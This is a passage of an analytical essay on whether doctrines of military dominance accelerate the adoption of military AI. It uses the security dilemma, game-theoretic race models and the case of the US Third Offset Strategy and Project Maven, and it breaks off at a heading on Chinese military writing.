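# Doctrines of military dominance and the rush to adopt military AI

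## What military dominance means and why it might speed up AI adoption

Military dominance is superiority so large that a rival cannot effectively contest an operation. Some states, above all the United States, have made gaining and keeping it an official aim. Over the past decade, that aim has become linked to artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces use to sort surveillance images, pick out targets, plan operations and steer drones. Officials who want dominance often argue that their forces must field AI before any rival does. It is less clear that the aim speeds up adoption, since much of the technology is commercial and most armies would want some of it anyway.

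Adoption here means bringing a technology into regular use in the armed forces, with the training and organisation it needs. This can happen years after inventing or buying the technology.

### Dominance, superiority and doctrine

Two sides are at parity when they are roughly equal and neither can count on winning. Superiority is an advantage that still leaves the weaker side able to do harm, and dominance is a greater advantage. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) makes a similar distinction for air warfare. Air superiority lets a force operate at a given time and place "without prohibitive interference", though it may last only an afternoon and the force may still lose aircraft. Air supremacy, which is close to dominance but only in the air, leaves the opponent "incapable of effective interference" anywhere in the area of operations.

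"Doctrine" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the American military, joint doctrine is a body of principles on how to use the forces it has. *Joint Doctrine*, a page from the US Defense Department's technical library (DTIC), describes it as what the forces teach and believe works best. According to the dictionary, it is neither policy nor strategy. In political speech, a doctrine is a government's declared position on what its forces are for and how strong they must be. Dominance is a doctrine mostly in this broader sense. American statements of it come from planning guidance and "vision" papers, and a vision paper does not by itself oblige anyone to buy anything.

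### How the American aim took shape

The modern version dates from the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 Abram Shulsky, a Pentagon official, helped to draft the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that guides the armed services' plans and budgets. Shulsky wrote that the United States would have to stay a "generation ahead" in weapons technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), which published the declassified drafts. The first objective of the 18 February 1992 version, excerpted in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992), was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" on the scale of the Soviet Union. That meant keeping any hostile power from controlling Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet territory or Southwest Asia. *Choosing Primacy* (2018) treats the draft as a blueprint for extending the supremacy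 the United States had gained from the Soviet collapse.

The drafters did not expect Cold War budgets to last. As the National Security Archive recounts, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney and his advisers wanted cheaper ways to head off future threats, and one of them was to keep the lead in new weapons such as smart munitions. This is perhaps the oldest link between dominance and fast adoption. A government that means to outclass everyone with a smaller force has to find the advantage somewhere, and technology is the obvious place. (The same reasoning lies behind offset strategies, which are plans to cancel a rival's advantage, often in numbers, with superior technology.)

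Ullman and Wade (1996), in *Shock and Awe*, added speed to the idea of dominance. Writing with a group that included three former commanders, they proposed a doctrine of "rapid dominance". "Rapid" meant moving before an adversary can react, or within the time the adversary takes to notice something, understand it, choose a response and carry it out (its decision cycle). "Dominance" meant total control of the situation, including what the adversary perceives and whether it has the will to resist. The force would need near-total knowledge of itself, its enemy and its surroundings. Ullman and Wade warned that the doctrine would not solve every problem or make up for bad policy, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq bore out some of their caution. Baghdad fell in 20 days, but within six months military people were avoiding the phrase "shock and awe", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Happened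 to Shock and Awe?*

Official papers from the same years also stressed speed. *Joint Vision 2010*, issued in 1996 by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, named "full-spectrum dominance" as the key characteristic they sought for the forces of the next century. Their *Joint Vision 2020* (2000) gave the official definition, which is the ability of American forces, alone or with partners, to "defeat any adversary and control any situation" in every kind of operation, from nuclear deterrence and major wars to peacekeeping and disaster relief. The domains are space, sea, land, air and information. A Pentagon news item, *Joint Vision 2020 Emphasizes Full-spectrum Dominance* (2000), presented the paper as the blueprint the department would follow.

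The Joint Chiefs of Staff hedged this aim more than its name suggests. In 2000 they wrote that dominance would not mean winning without losses or difficulty, and that no technology could remove the friction of war. They expected rivals to buy much of the same equipment on the commercial market, so the United States would "not necessarily sustain a wide technological advantage" in all areas. They also expected rivals to adapt by avoiding American strengths and looking for weak points. They had already conceded in 1996 that technology would help less in cities and jungles, that a force built on information would attract attacks on its information systems, and that new equipment might make the force too specialised.

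On a careful reading, full-spectrum dominance means being able to win any kind of operation, and the chiefs thought that leaders, training and organisation would matter more than equipment. A government could hold this aim and still accept a rival's lead in a particular technology, but governments may not read the doctrine so carefully.

### Three routes from doctrine to fast adoption

A state that wants a safe lead in every domain has more occasions to act than one content with parity, because it must respond when a rival merely gets closer, not only when the rival pulls ahead. If there are five domains with, say, four kinds of operation in each, a rival's progress could open a gap in any of twenty places, and one gap is enough to justify a programme. In 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that armed forces that failed to adapt to new technology risked "premature obsolescence". This reasoning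 depends on officials treating dominance as a lead in every technology, a reading the chiefs themselves disowned in 2000.

A doctrine of dominance may also speed up adoption through budgets and careers. The 1992 draft guidance had a long section on the minimum capabilities that the strategy required, including priority areas for investment, and the services build their budgets from such guidance. The vision papers were more loosely tied to spending. According to a military news item on DVIDS, officials were to use Joint Vision 2010 in preparing the Chairman's Program Assessment, in which the country's top officer judges the services' spending plans. In 2000 the chiefs also asked for "a reasonable tolerance for errors and failures" in experiments with new equipment. An officer who backs an untried system takes a personal risk, and a doctrine that encourages such experiments presumably lowers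 it. But Joint Vision 2020 named no weapons to buy, and "full-spectrum dominance" is so broad that it can justify almost any programme. Some of the spending done in its name would probably have happened without it.

The third route is the most specific to AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set the goal of "decision superiority", meaning better decisions, made and carried out faster than an opponent can react. Suppose a force takes ten minutes to detect a target, identify it, choose a weapon and fire, and people spend eight of those minutes reading screens and passing messages. Faster missiles can save only part of the other two minutes. The human steps are the bottleneck, so a force that wants to decide faster has reason to buy software that shortens them. If the opponent does the same, the force has to act faster still to stay ahead.

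This seems to be the strongest of the three arguments, since it gives a reason to prefer machines in particular. But it is incomplete, because the chiefs wanted better decisions as well as faster ones, and they noted that better information does not automatically produce better decisions without suitable training and command arrangements. The full doctrine of decision superiority would therefore also give a reason to test a system before relying on it.

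### The security dilemma

Rivals also respond to what the leading state does, and the standard account of how they respond is the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. No government above the states can guarantee their safety, so each has to worry about what another state's forces could do, whatever that state intends. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

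Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. He tests this by asking whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack, and whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

Whether a build-up levels off depends on the result of the spending test. Suppose one state adds 100 units of force. If defence has the advantage, its rival may need only 50 to feel as safe as before, and the first state then answers with 25. The additions keep halving, and the two states add 200 in total. If each response is a fraction r of the one before, and r is below 1, the total is finite and equals 100/(1 − r). If offence has the advantage and each side must answer 100 with 120, the additions grow from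 100 to 120 to 144 and so on until one state runs out of money or the two reach an agreement. A mistaken belief that offence has the advantage can also drive a build-up. Before 1914, European leaders thought the attacker had a large advantage and armed accordingly, but in the war that followed, trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

The other variable is whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. When they can, a state that only wants safety can buy defensive arms without frightening others, and the others get warning if its aims change. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

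| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and each side has reason to strike first | The dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Postures differ** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; states get warning | Doubly stable |

Software makes the second variable hard to apply. The signs of a defensive weapon that Jervis lists are physical. It cannot move, like a fort or a fixed gun, or it cannot reach far into enemy territory. He adds that states usually get warning because offensive weapons take time to build and are difficult to hide. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage has no range or weight, and it can help a defender spot an invading column or help the invader find the defender's reserves. Observers can count tanks, but they cannot tell from outside a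 data centre what the models inside are for, and an update may change a system's use overnight. Hardware still gives some indication, because software cannot enable a battery of interceptor missiles to seize territory or turn a short-range drone into a long-range one. AI therefore pushes rivals towards the top row of the table, but how far depends on the machines it runs.

When a state announces that it seeks dominance, the ability to control any situation, it invites others to take everything it buys as a sign that it wants the option of attacking. Jervis observes that states draw conclusions about another state's intentions when it acquires more arms than defence seems to need. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused to let Japan have 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and insisted on 60. The Japanese spokesman took this as a sign that the Americans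 wanted to keep the option of attacking.

### Deterrence and arms races

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making it look likely to fail or to bring the attacker too much harm. Deterrence by denial persuades a government that its attack would fail, for example by using mines, coastal missiles and air defences to stop an invasion fleet from landing. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with unbearable retaliation, even though the attack may succeed at first. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of punishment. Jervis argues that attack makes no sense because the attacker would be destroyed in turn, provided that the victim keeps a second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike).

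Dominance is an ambitious form of denial. If no rival can contest an operation, no rival should expect to gain by starting a war. But dominance threatens a rival that relies on punishment for its own safety. Jervis points out that between nuclear powers the ordinary meanings of offense and defense reverse, and shielding one's cities or destroying the other side's missiles on the ground becomes offensive because it removes the other side's power to retaliate. The chiefs' definition of full-spectrum dominance includes conflicts involving nuclear forces. Rivals could no longer deter a state that fully achieved it, so they can be expected to resist.

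Two rivals can both buy AI without being in an arms race. The term should mean a competitive build-up in which each side acts largely in response to the other. In parallel modernisation, two forces buy similar equipment at similar times for their own reasons, such as old systems wearing out or a useful technology becoming cheap. The test is whether one side would have slowed down if the other had stopped. Jervis gives an example in which the answer is yes for one weapon and no for another. Land-based missiles can destroy each other, so each side must watch the other's numbers. Submarine-launched missiles, he argued, do not threaten the other side's submarines, so each side can decide how many it needs regardless of the other's total.

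Spending totals alone cannot show whether rivalry is driving military AI adoption, because spending would also rise if countries were modernising in parallel, each for its own reasons. Better evidence would be a purchase made soon after a rival's, a system built to counter a particular weapon, or officials who cited the rival in private as well as when asking for money. Parallel modernisation is a serious possibility because much AI comes from the commercial sector.

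### The case for superiority

Defenders of dominance reject much of this. They argue that clear superiority keeps the peace and discourages competition, because rivals won't start a war or enter a race they are sure to lose. Critics of the 1992 draft also tended to overlook another part of its strategy. According to the National Security Archive, the draft said the United States would look after the interests of potential competitors such as Japan and Western Europe, so that they would feel no need to challenge it.

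This view has some merit, and some of the support for it comes from Jervis himself. He writes that states able to survive a surprise attack have a margin for error and need not match every move. He cites the Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought their country was safe enough even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Ullman and Wade likewise thought that American predominance had given the country "the luxury of time" to rethink defence, and they worried about the inertia that came with success. If they are right, dominance itself slows adoption, and fear of losing dominance speeds it up. The same doctrine could then produce either caution or haste, depending on how secure the lead looks.

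Jervis cautions, however, that a state that is safe because it is stronger than most others is also in a position to exploit them, so they grow apprehensive and arm. When The New York Times published the leaked guidance in March 1992, some foreign policy analysts similarly complained that its chauvinistic tone might encourage other powers to catch up by buying advanced weapons. The Pentagon dropped the phrase about a new rival but kept most of the ideas. Both the Joint Chiefs and Ullman and Wade believed in dominance, but they too predicted that adversaries would look for ways around American strength. It seems quite possible that superiority deters open war but moves the competition to fields where the leader is weak or nobody has a settled lead. Many governments have seen AI as such a field for much of the period since 2014.

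Only cases can show how much of this happens in practice. For each one, we need to ask what the doctrine required of the armed forces, what they adopted and how fast, and whether other states reacted to the posture or to something else, such as a war they had watched or a technology they wanted for their own reasons.

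## A simple model of the choice between fielding early and testing first

Suppose two states, Aland and Beland, have each developed the same kind of military AI, such as software that picks out targets in drone footage. Each can field it now, with its faults, or test it for another year first, and neither knows what the other will choose. The hypothetical numbers below represent how much each state values each outcome, with Aland's payoff listed first.

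| | Beland tests first | Beland fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **Aland tests first** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Aland fields early** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both states test first, both get reliable software and neither falls behind. If only one fields early, it leads for a while but can't fully trust its software, so it gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 1. If both field early, neither leads and both have software they can't fully trust.

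If its rival tests, a state gets 4 by testing and 3 by rushing, so it does better to test. If its rival rushes, it gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing, so it does better to rush. The model therefore has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), one where both states test and one where both rush. In each, neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the others to leave.

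Aland's best choice depends on the probability p that Beland tests. The expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, for testing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for fielding early. Testing is therefore better only if p is above 1/2. A state with no wish to lead may still rush if it thinks its rival will probably do the same, which is a simple case of the security dilemma.

### Adding a wish to dominate

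If a state gets a bonus d from being alone in the lead, fielding early alone is worth 3 + d, and testing is the better choice only if p exceeds 1/(2 − d). With d = 0.5, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to test would test without the bonus (expected payoffs of 2.8 for testing and 2.6 for fielding early) but field early with it (2.8 and 2.9). At d = 1 the threshold reaches 1, and for any larger bonus fielding early is better whatever the rival does. If both states have a bonus that large, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each fields early although both would prefer that neither did.

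One ambitious state is enough to make both field early. Suppose Aland has a bonus of d = 2 and Beland has none. Aland fields early whatever Beland does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if Beland tests first, and 2 instead of 1 if Beland fields early. Beland can work this out, so it fields early too and gets 2 instead of 1. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4 by testing first, and Aland never collects its bonus because it isn't alone in the lead. The same thing happens if Aland is less ambitious but has announced that it seeks dominance and Beland believes it. Beland will then field early, and Aland does best to field early as well.

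Fear of falling behind has a different effect from ambition. Suppose being left behind is worth −10 instead of 1, with no bonus for leading. Testing now requires p above 12/13, which is a great deal of trust, but two states with that much trust can still both test. If ambition raises d above 1, the safe outcome in which both test is no longer possible, however much the states reassure each other.

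### When accidents cost more than falling behind

So far the model has given little weight to the accidents that fielding early can cause. If accidents lower the payoff from fielding early by c, a state gets 3 + d − c when it fields early alone and 2 − c when both do. When c is above 1, a state whose rival has fielded early gets more by testing (1) than by following (less than 1). Beland then no longer has to trust Aland in order to test, because if Aland rushes, Beland would rather let it find the faults.

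This also restrains moderate ambition. With d = 2 and c = 1.5, Aland would get 3.5 by rushing alone and 4 by testing, so both states test. With d = 3 and the same c, Aland would get 4.5 by rushing alone, so it rushes while Beland waits. In general, Aland will test when its rival tests only if c is larger than d − 1.

*Dangerous Changes* (Kuo 2022) argues that innovation can make a military fight worse, and that this is most likely when a state's commitments outstrip its resources. The state then strips existing forces to pay for new ones without clear evidence that the new ones work. A state that wants superiority in every domain has many commitments, so it may run this risk more than most.

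But Beland's choice depends heavily on who suffers from an accident. Suppose the accident is a false alarm that starts a war, and both states suffer whichever of them caused it. Once Aland has rushed, Beland gets 1 − c by testing and 2 − c by rushing. Since c is subtracted from both payoffs, Beland rushes however large c is, assuming that its own haste adds no further danger.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies a shared cost of this kind to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two identical countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one reaches AGI first. The outcome depends on whether the shared cost exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone, which is the added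 chance of coming first multiplied by the gap between first and second prize. In a made-up example, the prizes are 10 and 2 and accelerating alone raises the chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, so the gain is 2. A shared cost of 1 leaves both countries in a prisoner's dilemma. A cost of 3 makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too, so restraint still requires the countries to trust each other.

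Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint can then last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development has higher payoffs in the meantime, because each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. A repeated game seems to fit ordinary military AI better, since forces buy and update it for years. In the illustration with d = 2, Aland gains 1 in the year it rushes and loses 2 in every year after. If the rivalry has no known end, that deters Aland as long as it values each year at more than a third of the year before. This deterrent depends on Beland noticing that Aland has rushed, which it may not do when the change is in software.

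### Races in which rivals trade safety for speed

The best-known formal model of an AI race treats testing as a matter of degree. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team randomly receives a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of success, and failure means disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster. The other teams' safety levels do not affect this risk. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a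 disaster. A government that regards second place as defeat has an e close to 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε/n to the chance that the team wins and then causes a disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, that probability is 50 percent. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero, while having five teams with e still at 1 raises it to 80 percent.

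More surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if each knows neither team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. When everything is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes every precaution when its lead is big enough and almost none when a rival is close behind. This supports the argument that secure superiority gives a state time to be careful. It also suggests that the dangerous period comes when a state used to dominance sees a rival catching up.

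Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance raises the chance of victory. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time at m = 1 and 98 percent of the time at m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chances more. Public information is worse than private information only when decisiveness is high (above about 6 in the case they plot). Below that, public information is better, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

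Their historical examples include the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961, the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to their 40. The early rush fits the model, in which a state that believes it is weak takes more risks. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and fear of being behind can hardly explain most of them.

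In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up with the leader before using a risky technology.

These models also need care when applied to the software that armies are fielding now, because a slightly better program for sorting images or scheduling repairs is unlikely to be decisive in a contest between great powers. For most military AI, m is probably low, in which case the models predict much less corner-cutting than they do for a race to a single all-important invention.

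### When self-interest favours a pause

The other extreme is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that a state can sometimes do better by pausing work on it, whereas critics of a moratorium often say that each state would do better to keep racing whatever the other did. In the paper's model, two states each choose either to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or to pause, which carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C may be larger than any gain from winning, unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

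For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed (0.1 on the model's scale), the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8, so a state that cares less about coming first needs less fear of catastrophe to pause when it expects the other to.

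An unequal race can turn out differently. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 2 or 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". A dominant state that wants a moratorium may therefore have to persuade its weaker rival.

The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. If a catastrophe is k times as bad as victory is good, a mutual pause is stable once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + k). For k = 9, that threshold is 10 percent. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, for the same reason that fear alone could not remove the safe outcome in the illustration. One reader objected that victory might be as good as catastrophe is bad, in which case the probability would have to exceed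 50 percent for a pause to be stable.

These results depend heavily on inputs that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. They also give both states the same C. Their model makes pausing unusually attractive, because two states that both pause still finish the race, and do so safely. A real moratorium might last for decades or never lead to a safe system. They cite open letters, polls and official steps, mostly from 2023 and 2024, to argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. One of those steps was President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The conditional claim seems sound, since it requires only that governments fear catastrophe enough, but whether they do is a separate question.

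### Why leading militaries often adopt slowly

In all these models, a state chooses how fast to move, but armed forces often can't, and the strongest may be among the slowest. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. A leading military usually has the money, but organisational change is harder because a force that believes it is already ahead is difficult to persuade that it needs disruptive change.

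His main example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw the carrier mostly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, used the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own, and this transformed naval warfare. Admirals who had risen by commanding battleships had little reason to welcome a ship that made them less important.

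The obstacle varies with the kind of AI. Horowitz contrasts Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Maven helped people do an existing job and threatened nobody of high status. The X-47B could have disrupted how the force was organised, and the US military did not fund its production.

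Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds the same problem today. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, argues that decades of American preeminence have left entrenched habits, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base. The Army, for example, took twelve years to replace its fitness test. CNAS (2026), however, points to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service for its staff, as evidence that the department now uses AI more than most large companies do. The two findings are compatible if Horowitz is right, because neither an office chatbot nor Maven displaces fighter pilots or their aircraft.

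A government with a doctrine of dominance may value the lead highly and still be unable to field military AI early. If so, its loud official demands for speed could be a sign of how slowly its forces are moving. Rivals hear those demands too, and may respond before the forces have changed much.

The choice also depends on how long a lead would last. Horowitz expects AI to spread quickly if military uses stay close to commercial ones, as railways did in the nineteenth century, and more slowly if they come from secret defence research, as stealth aircraft did. If AI spreads quickly, d should be small, because the bonus for being alone in the lead soon runs out. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that the competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first.

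### What the models leave out

The illustration treats testing as pure delay. Steckler argues that trust in AI systems will decide how widely soldiers use them, and so recommends modernising the Pentagon's testing instead of gutting it. If Steckler is right, the state that tests first may also be the first to adopt AI in the full sense. It is also possible to expect too much of testing, since some faults appear only in real operations. A force can learn about these faults by giving a system to one unit while the others wait. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, would be more realistic than a choice between racing and pausing.

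States are not single players either. Companies want contracts, the armed services protect their budgets, and an elected government may care more about the next vote than about a rival's plans ten years from now. The table also omits some of a laggard's options, such as copying the leader cheaply or sabotaging it. Abraham and colleagues note that a strong enough advantage for the second mover would change the game completely. The payoffs also exclude people outside the two states, although civilians in a third country may be the ones who suffer when a targeting system fails.

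The model's biggest limitation for judging real cases is that the payoffs can't be observed. Two states that both field AI early might be in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt that has failed through mistrust, or simply modernising in parallel. These situations look the same from outside, but reassurance or a less ambitious doctrine would make much difference only in the first two.

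## The American Third Offset Strategy and how China and Russia read it

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a plan to keep American forces ahead of China and Russia using robots, autonomous systems and big data. Officials called it the Third Offset Strategy, and AI soon became central to it. Chinese officers and engineers wrote about it at length. The case can therefore help show whether seeking military superiority sped up the adoption of AI in the United States, and whether it did the same in a rival.

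### From nuclear weapons to precision strike

The name refers to two earlier efforts. In the early 1950s the Soviet bloc had larger conventional forces than the West, and President Eisenhower's "New Look" policy relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in strategic nuclear weapons, so the Pentagon looked for an advantage in conventional ones. According to CNA, an American defence research organisation, the results included stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons, new surveillance and battle-management systems, and the military use of GPS. Together these formed a battle network, in which sensors find a target, computers pass on its position and a guided weapon hits it. If the Warsaw Pact had invaded Western Europe, NATO would have used such weapons against the second wave of attacking forces.

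*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) warns against accepting this story uncritically. The labels "first" and "second" offset came later, mostly from people who advocated a third. Because the Warsaw Pact never invaded, nobody knows whether either offset would have stopped an invasion.

The second offset was also slow to reach the troops. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who ran the third, described the delay in a November 2015 conversation transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*. He said that fifteen years after the Pentagon settled on the second offset, more American bass fishermen than soldiers owned GPS receivers, and that only a small part of the force that fought the Gulf War could fire guided weapons.

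### Why the Pentagon wanted a third

By 2014 other countries had guided weapons too. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, told Congress in January 2015 that China had built accurate missiles to attack aircraft carriers and airfields (quoted in Cheung and Mahnken, 2018, *The Gathering Pacific Storm*). Such weapons could keep American forces out of a region or make it very dangerous for them to operate there, which planners call anti-access/area denial. Meanwhile the Pentagon had spent more than a decade on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Greg Grant, a former assistant to Work, recalled in an interview with Manea (2025) that the department was "strategically adrift" in 2014.

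"American dominance in key warfighting domains is eroding", Hagel wrote in the memo that launched the effort, quoted by the Foreign Policy Association. According to AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014), the stated purpose was to "sustain and advance our military superiority". Yet Hagel had said earlier that year that the United States still had a decisive edge over any potential adversary. He was acting because rivals were getting closer, and a country that aims for dominance has to respond to that even while it is ahead.

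Work described the aim more modestly. He said in 2015 that the only purpose of offset strategies was to make conventional deterrence so strong that a war between great powers became very unlikely. But he also said that he judged great powers by their capabilities, not their intentions. If Chinese and Russian planners judged the United States the same way, his assurance about deterrence would have done little to reassure them, which is close to a textbook security dilemma.

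### Learning machines, human-machine teams and autonomous weapons

Hagel's speech named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) explained that the military wanted autonomy because remote-controlled drones need many operators, whom it could no longer afford, and a constant radio link, which an enemy could jam. A year later Work had narrowed the list to human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, which he called the big idea and divided into five parts.

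- **Learning machines** would respond to attacks too fast for people to handle, such as cyberattacks, jamming or missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound.
- **Human-machine collaboration** meant that a computer would help a person to make better decisions faster. Work's example was the F-35 fighter, which combines data from its sensors and displays the result in the pilot's helmet.
- **Assisted human operations** would give soldiers wearable electronics and combat apps, and send a robot through a breach ahead of them.
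- **Human-machine combat teaming** would pair crewed and uncrewed systems. The Army was already pairing its Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones.
- **Autonomous weapons** would keep working when an enemy cut their links. Engineers were, for instance, adapting a small guided bomb to find its target without GPS.

A single network would connect all five. This is close to the "decision superiority" that the Joint Chiefs wanted in 2000, with machine learning added for speed. Work argued that people should stay in the loop because an algorithm learns from old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy. He cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers.

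There was little evidence that AI was ready for this. A panel of the Pentagon's scientific advisers had told Work that AI and autonomy were at a turning point, but that they could not prove it. Work did not expect the United States to keep its lead for forty years. He said others would copy the American ideas quickly, but would still be followers. *Beyond the Third Offset*, by Hasik (2018), suggests that the United States may have no lasting advantage in AI and autonomy.

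### What the Pentagon adopted

At first the strategy produced mostly committees and plans. Work set up a panel of senior officials and an informal group known as the Breakfast Club to push the ideas through the Pentagon, which also opened an office in Silicon Valley to find commercial technology. Work was asked after a year what he had achieved, and he answered that the Pentagon had mainly organised itself and thought about the problem.

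Congress allotted only $0.4 billion to the Third Offset, less than a tenth of one percent of a defence budget of about $580 billion, according to the Chinese military analyst Fan Gaoyue in a chapter of Cheung and Mahnken's book. By his count, annual spending on military computer systems rose from $6 billion to $38 billion in nine years during the second offset.

Project Maven was much faster. Work created it on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the department had to "move much faster" on AI to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. Maven's first task was to analyse drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team had to get images labelled, use them to train or adapt object-recognition software, find the computing power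 to run it, and build it into existing military systems in 90-day "sprints". According to a 2017 Department of Defense article, the software had to recognise 38 types of object. The team reported directly to Work every month.

The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and by the end of the year intelligence analysts were using its software against ISIS. Most American weapons programmes take years or decades to reach operational use.

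The aim of superiority seems to have sped Maven up by giving it a powerful sponsor. Work's memo begins with rival powers, and a small team that answers to the deputy secretary can skip many of the usual delays. But ISIS had no AI for the Pentagon to keep up with, and analysts needed the software because drones were recording far more video than they could watch. They would have needed it even without competition from China.

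In June 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI across the armed services. Its early projects included predicting when helicopters would need repairs and mapping wildfires, which civilian organisations might also want to do. The Pentagon merged the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022.

Progress on autonomous weapons was slower. According to Breaking Defense, the defence analyst Ben FitzGerald asked in 2014 whether putting autonomy first would lead to a drone instead of the next manned fighter, or only to a few more small missiles. The Air Force has since ordered a manned fighter, the F-47.

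Gentile and colleagues nonetheless judged the Third Offset a success on two counts, because the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted its main ideas and the Pentagon worked more closely with Silicon Valley. They thought it was too early to say whether it had offset any Chinese or Russian capability. They wrote their study for the Pentagon's own joint history office. Both successes concern how officials thought and whom they worked with. In 2014 it was still "somewhat heretical" in the department to call China and Russia adversaries. By 2018 this was official policy, so the strategy changed what the Pentagon said about its rivals well before it changed most US forces.

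### Chinese writing on military AI, 1988 to 2022

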